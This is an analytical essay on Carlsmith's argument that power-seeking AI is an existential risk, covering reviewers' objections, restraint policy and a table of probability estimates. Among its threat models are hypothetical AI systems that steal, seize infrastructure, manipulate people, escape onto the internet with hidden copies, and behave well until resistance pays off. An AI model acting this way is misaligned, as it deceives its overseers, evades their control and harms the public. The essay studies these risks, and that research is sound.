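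Often, though, neither position includes the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers A, where it is certain to be satisfied, to B, where its chance is five sixths. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, where its chance is a half rather than a third. So we can't always say which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

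Tarsney argues that this problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Even then, an agent might not seek power if it was already satisfied or the downsides were very large. If many actors are powerful and none can hope for absolute power, he thinks the usefulness of power may be a relatively weak guide to what AI agents will do.

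That is a problem for the aggregate version of the argument, because this reply is weakest in a world of many competing systems. Carlsmith now admits that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He says we have to compare an agent's best way of seeking power with its best alternative, considering its chance of success, what happens if it fails, and any reluctance it has about the steps involved.

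He gives the example of an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values a successful theft at 100, being caught at −200 and keeping her job at 20. With a 60% chance of success, the theft is worth −20 to her, less than keeping her job, so she stays honest. With a 95% chance it is worth 85, and only a moral reluctance that outweighs the extra 65 would stop her. An agent that could take power very easily needs strong scruples or a very attractive alternative to leave it alone, while fear of failure may be enough to deter one that would find it hard.

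Premise 4 can survive much of Thorstad's objection because it requires far less than an attempt to rule the world. A model that would steal whenever it predicted it would almost certainly get away with it might never try to disempower anyone. But if a million copies were managing people's money, all of them would have the same tendency to steal, and losses of $1 million per copy would reach the trillion-dollar threshold. Neither the theorems nor Thorstad's criticisms of them can settle whether developers will deploy such a model, because that depends on how it is trained and tested.

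## Why might humanity fail to correct the failures in time?

Premise 5 is that misaligned power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability, assuming AI systems had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. He saw a very big difference between that much damage and the loss of all human control, especially if AI improves slowly. But he also thought a world where things had gone that wrong would be in a dire position. People might then respond effectively, but he considered this "far from certain".

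### The hopeful case

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will contain them each time. Each incident could also make the next one less likely. Companies might recall products and change their safety standards, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. After a frightening enough failure, they might even ban whole classes of automated systems, which would have seemed out of the question before.

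People have held back from powerful technologies in the past. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, probably too much. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021 than did. Humanity has also refrained from cloning people, mainly for ethical reasons.

These precedents show that fear and moral disapproval can outweigh strong incentives. But a country that gave up nuclear power could burn gas instead, and no country fell behind its rivals by refusing to clone people. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since they do make a country more powerful, but a weapons programme needs rare materials and large facilities that other countries can look for.

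### How correction could fail

One danger is a fast take-off, in which AI moves very quickly from one level of ability to a much higher and riskier one, perhaps because AI systems do more and more of the research. People would then have less time to learn from failures and respond to them, and they would be doing so amid general upheaval. A short lead would also give a larger advantage in capability. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a developer or AI system that is six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

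Writers on AI risk often conflate several ideas about take-off. Carlsmith points out that take-off can be fast without breaking from past trends, without leaving any one developer far ahead, and without any system improving itself. He doesn't assume any of these, because he thinks correction could fail even if progress is gradual.

Humanity could fail to correct the failures if, for instance, the known ways of making systems safe are too expensive. Researchers call this extra cost an alignment tax. If a safe system costs three times as much to run as an unsafe one, a defender with the same budget as an attacker can run only a third as many copies. Cautious developers would also lose customers because their systems cost more. The failures could then continue and get worse even though everyone could see them.

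Systems with long-term goals might also behave well for years after deployment because resisting is not yet worth the risk. Carlsmith suggests that they could start to resist once other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation enough to improve their chances. If many systems were waiting, one serious failure could set off others when people were least able to deal with them.

Finally, people might be unable to take back the power a system had gained, or might decide that doing so would do too much damage. A system could have so many hidden copies that removing them all would mean shutting down the internet, or it could control weapons that would make a long conflict disastrous. Humans might then agree to share power with it or try to confine it to some limited domain. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because a system that had long-term goals and had already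 taken power against people's wishes would still have reasons to take more.

### Would rival systems keep each other in check?

Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of the outside reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to comment on the report. As of about July 2021, he accepted Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 but gave premise 5 only 20% (*Alignment report reviewer questions*, 2021). He saw human society as a collection of people, companies and countries with bad aims, which competition keeps in check. He thought Amazon was very powerful but served other people's purposes reasonably well, and that even China, which he considered badly misaligned, had not taken over the world.

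Aschenbrenner expects dangerous AI systems to appear when many other capable ones already exist. People could use those other systems to defend computer networks, or tell one system to fight another. AI also needs hardware, so a navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy data centres. He adds that societies are usually too cautious about new technology, as when the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects while the virus was still spreading.

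He concludes that humanity would lose control only in rather special circumstances. Either some system would have to improve explosively and leave everyone else behind, or many different systems would have to deceive people in a correlated way for years, until humans had given them control of the armed forces.

In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith argues that AI systems could keep each other in check without leaving humans any power. He imagines very capable systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. None of them can defeat the rest, but humans can no longer compete with any of them.

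Humans therefore need to stay competitive. They could do this by building aligned APS systems, provided these were not much weaker or more expensive than misaligned ones. Otherwise they would have to rely on advantages such as simpler AI tools, control of computing power and existing armies, which Carlsmith thinks would be a temporary fix at best. He also doubts that humans could easily set one misaligned system against another. People who want their system to win have reason to give it more resources and autonomy, which is dangerous if the system would seek power for itself.

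Carlsmith doesn't think the systems need a common plan either. If nobody knows how to build an aligned APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He also expects some smaller seizures of power to go uncorrected. For example, a system that escaped onto the internet and quietly made money might become another problem that the world lives with. He takes some comfort, however, in expecting that many systems and a slow take-off would lead to complicated bargaining with humans rather than a single group of AI systems united against them.

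Carlsmith is right that competition between AI systems would not by itself protect humans. But simpler tools and control of hardware could be very valuable even if they worked for only ten years, because people might use that time to learn how to build safe systems. Carlsmith's and Aschenbrenner's estimates are also closer than they look, because Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment.

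### Soares and Lifland on the response

Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expects people to respond badly even to blatant warnings. In one of his scenarios, an AI system draws up plans to kill all humans, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing. Critics warn that the training has only hidden the problem, but the developers go ahead. Soares cites the world's response to the coronavirus as a reason for his pessimism.

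Carlsmith replies that the head of an AI company who read such a plan would probably react more strongly, though he is less sure about subtler signs. He also points out that some kinds of incompetence could help. People are often suspicious of strange technologies and may overreact to small accidents, as they have with self-driving cars.

Soares thinks that few systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage but still weak enough for humans to correct. This fits with his view that AI abilities may improve in jumps. He argues that doing 90% of the reasoning needed to design a microscopic machine does not produce a machine that does 90% of the job. Carlsmith answers that early aircraft flew only a few hundred feet and then gradually improved. He is more persuaded by Soares's point that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds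 cannot.

Carlsmith partly shares this worry. He told Aschenbrenner that there might be only a narrow range of ability in which a system could frighten the world into a moratorium but still fail to take over. If so, a trillion-dollar failure by a single system would probably come too late to be a useful warning. The argument is much weaker if thousands of smaller failures cause the damage, because none of the systems responsible need be close to taking over.

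The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report in 2022, thinks Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach lasting safety. He compares this to a board game, where players aim for a position from which they can expect to win. For example, the main developers might have slowed down, while safe AI systems stop others from building dangerous ones. Lifland thinks asking how a catastrophe would happen makes it too easy to forget how many developers have to behave safely.

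If, for illustration, there were a 2% chance each year of a failure that was never corrected, the chance of getting through forty years without one would be only about 45%. Carlsmith replied that a focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other questions, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it was important to reach a state in which nobody would deploy systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have made this clearer. Lifland thought one could study which states would be stable enough to avoid a catastrophe without asking whether they were ideal.

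### What restraint could achieve and what it could cost

In his March 2026 essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith is more hopeful about national laws than about international agreements, though not very hopeful about either. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, but the United States and China would find it hard to agree on an inspector they both trusted to do the same. Anything one country disclosed to show that its next system was safe might end up in the other's secret AI project.

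Controlling computing power offers the best opportunity, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could use this to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody would build and deploy AI capable of ending the world.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken these controls. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could do so in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress, while automated research could speed it up.

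This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument about hardware, though he was thinking mainly of governments destroying data centres after a system has gone wrong. Carlsmith told him that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system might need only a small share of the world's supply to be a serious threat. Controls on hardware are probably more useful before anybody has trained such a system than afterwards.

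Delaying superintelligence by even a few years could be worthwhile. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that existential risks other than AI amount to about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be justified, depending on whether one considers people alive today or civilisation's whole future. He thinks research could easily achieve yearly reductions of this size early in a pause, but might not keep doing so for decades.

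Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Countries might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might use AI to gain military supremacy and force the others to stop. Governments might need frightening levels of surveillance to find every secret research project. Democracies that slowed down could also lose their lead to authoritarian states.

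Carlsmith admits that an unrestrained race could concentrate power too, and that extra time might help people protect checks and balances. He supports serious efforts at restraint, but accepts that a particular effort could do more harm than good even while the risk of misalignment remains significant.

### What the numbers add up to

Doubts about correction explain only part of Carlsmith's low total in 2021. If we treat premises 4 and 5 as certain and keep his other credences, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 5% to about 20%. If we instead treat only premises 1 and 2 as certain, it rises to about 10%. The 20% and 10% figures are illustrations, not Carlsmith's own estimates.

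Some critics think splitting the argument into many steps makes the overall probability too low. People are often reluctant to say that anything is more than 90% likely, but six steps at 90% each give only 53%, and twelve give 28%. People may also fail to imagine how much their view of the later premises should change if the earlier ones are true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

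Carlsmith accepts that these are real problems, but replies that a short argument can conceal how many things have to go wrong. In a discussion of his *draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he added that the solution is not to stop dividing claims into parts. His version with three premises gave the same total, but he admitted this was a limited check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

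The table compares his figures with those of some of the reviewers, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The reviewers gave most of their answers in 2021 and 2022. The last row gives the median answers of 21 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, from a survey that the company Good Judgment completed in May 2023. The first column of figures gives the product of each person's or group's answers for premises 1 to 3.

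| | Premises 1–3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 21% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 8% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 4% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 22% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.015% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Lifland | 44% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 52% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
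| Superforecasters | 42% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Soares used the version with three premises and arrived at 77%, which he thought was probably too low.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises about twice the probability Carlsmith did, but they were far more hopeful about what would happen next. Their overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their six medians. This proves little, because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median total. But Kokotajlo's own six figures multiply to only 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%. We would expect this if multiplication misses some routes to catastrophe or makes people's totals too low.

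In October 2023, Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters had changed his mind somewhat, but not greatly. He did not find their arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also taken into account before then that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

Carlsmith's later estimates were above 10% in May 2022 and "double-digit" in November 2025. The 2025 estimate had no 2070 deadline and did not refer to the six premises, so we can't tell whether his view changed. He gave no new credences for the separate premises either time, and he still used the 2021 figures when he compared his views with the superforecasters'.
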